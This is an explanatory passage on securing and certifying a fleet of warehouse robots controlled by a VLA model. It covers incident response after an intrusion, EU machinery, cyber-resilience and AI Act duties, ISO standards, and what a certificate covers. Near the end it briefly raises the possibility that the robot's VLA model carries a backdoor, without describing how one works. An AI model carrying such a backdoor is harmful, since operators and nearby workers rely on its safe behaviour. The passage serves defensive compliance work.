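If a robot publishes movement commands that don't match any of its tasks, the staff bring it to its safe state before investigating. They turn the motors off but leave its computer running, because a restart could erase traces of any attack from working memory. The network administrator blocks the robot at the firewall and revokes its key.

The next decision is whether to stop the other 19 robots. If the intruder used something the robots share, such as the supervisor's account, the signing key, the model or a flaw in the current software, all of them may be compromised. The others may be able to continue after a check if the intruder plugged a cable into an unlocked service socket. Until the cause is known, it is safer to assume that the other robots have the same weakness.

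Stopping 20 robots at once can block fire exits. The staff therefore need a list of these exits, and some of them must be able to release the brakes and push the robots away. Practising this twice a year also lets the builder measure how long it takes to clear the exits.

Before a robot returns to work, technicians reinstall everything from signed copies made before the attack, issue new keys and close the route the intruder used. They then repeat the attack inside the fence to check that another intruder couldn't get in the same way.

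### What the law and the standards require

In the European Union, the main law for such a robot is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a directive from 2006 and applies from 20 January 2027. Point 1.1.9 of its essential requirements, "Protection against corruption", requires that connecting another device to the machine not lead to a hazardous situation (Lexaris, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, 2023). The manufacturer has to identify and protect the software and data on which safety depends, and the machine has to collect evidence when someone interferes with them.

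Point 1.2.1 requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate to the risks, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard. It also requires a log of interventions and of safety software versions, available for five years after each upload. For machines with "self-evolving behaviour", software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the manufacturer must keep the data for one year. This phrase may not cover a model that stops learning before installation, but the records are easy to keep.

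Someone who changes a machine in a way its manufacturer didn't plan, and so creates a risk that requires new protective measures, can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. A warehouse that retrains a purchased robot's model should check whether this applies before installing the retrained model.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers products with digital elements sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The main duties, which apply from 11 December 2027, include assessing security risks, selling products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and providing security updates, normally for at least five years. The builder can't meet the 24-hour deadline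 without knowing which robots run the affected software, so the version records are useful here too.

The EU's AI Act now plays a smaller part. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I because applying the AI Act and machinery law together might lead to overlaps, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. EUROGIP, a French organisation for occupational safety, concludes that the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk AI no longer apply directly to machinery. In principle, manufacturers therefore don't need a separate conformity assessment under that Act, but they still have to assess the AI's risks as part of the machine.

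Standards turn these general duties into detailed requirements. ISO 10218:2025, the current standard for industrial robots, has one part for the robot and another for the complete application. It states functional safety requirements more explicitly than the 2011 edition, incorporates the guidance on robots that work beside people, and adds security requirements where an attack could affect safety. It has no acceptance test for a VLA model. Because the example robot has a moving base, it also needs a standard for driverless vehicles, such as ISO 3691-4.

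If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, meaning one whose reference the EU has published for a particular law, its product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised in May that manufacturers must assess risks even while harmonised standards are missing. It recommended that they use current technical standards and, to limit their liability, take account of the state of science and technology.

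### What a certificate covers

A robot can carry a CE mark without having been examined by an outside body. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists the Machinery Regulation's assessment procedures, which range from the manufacturer's own production control to an outside body's examination of the design. Certain systems that use self-evolving machine learning for a safety function need an outside assessment. The example robot's safety controller contains no learned model, so this requirement may not apply, but it could if the builder replaced the robot's scanner with a learned person detector.

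A certificate from an outside body shows that a particular version met named requirements under stated conditions when it was assessed. Certification of a safety controller is good evidence that the controller will brake when its input requires it, but it doesn't show that the scanner can see around this warehouse's shelves, that the VLA model has no backdoor or that the layers fail independently.

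Before relying on a certificate, a buyer should compare its scope with the robot as installed. If the certificate covers software version 2.1 in a fenced work area but the robot runs version 2.3 in an open aisle, the buyer needs the manufacturer's assessment of both differences and the results of the repeated tests.
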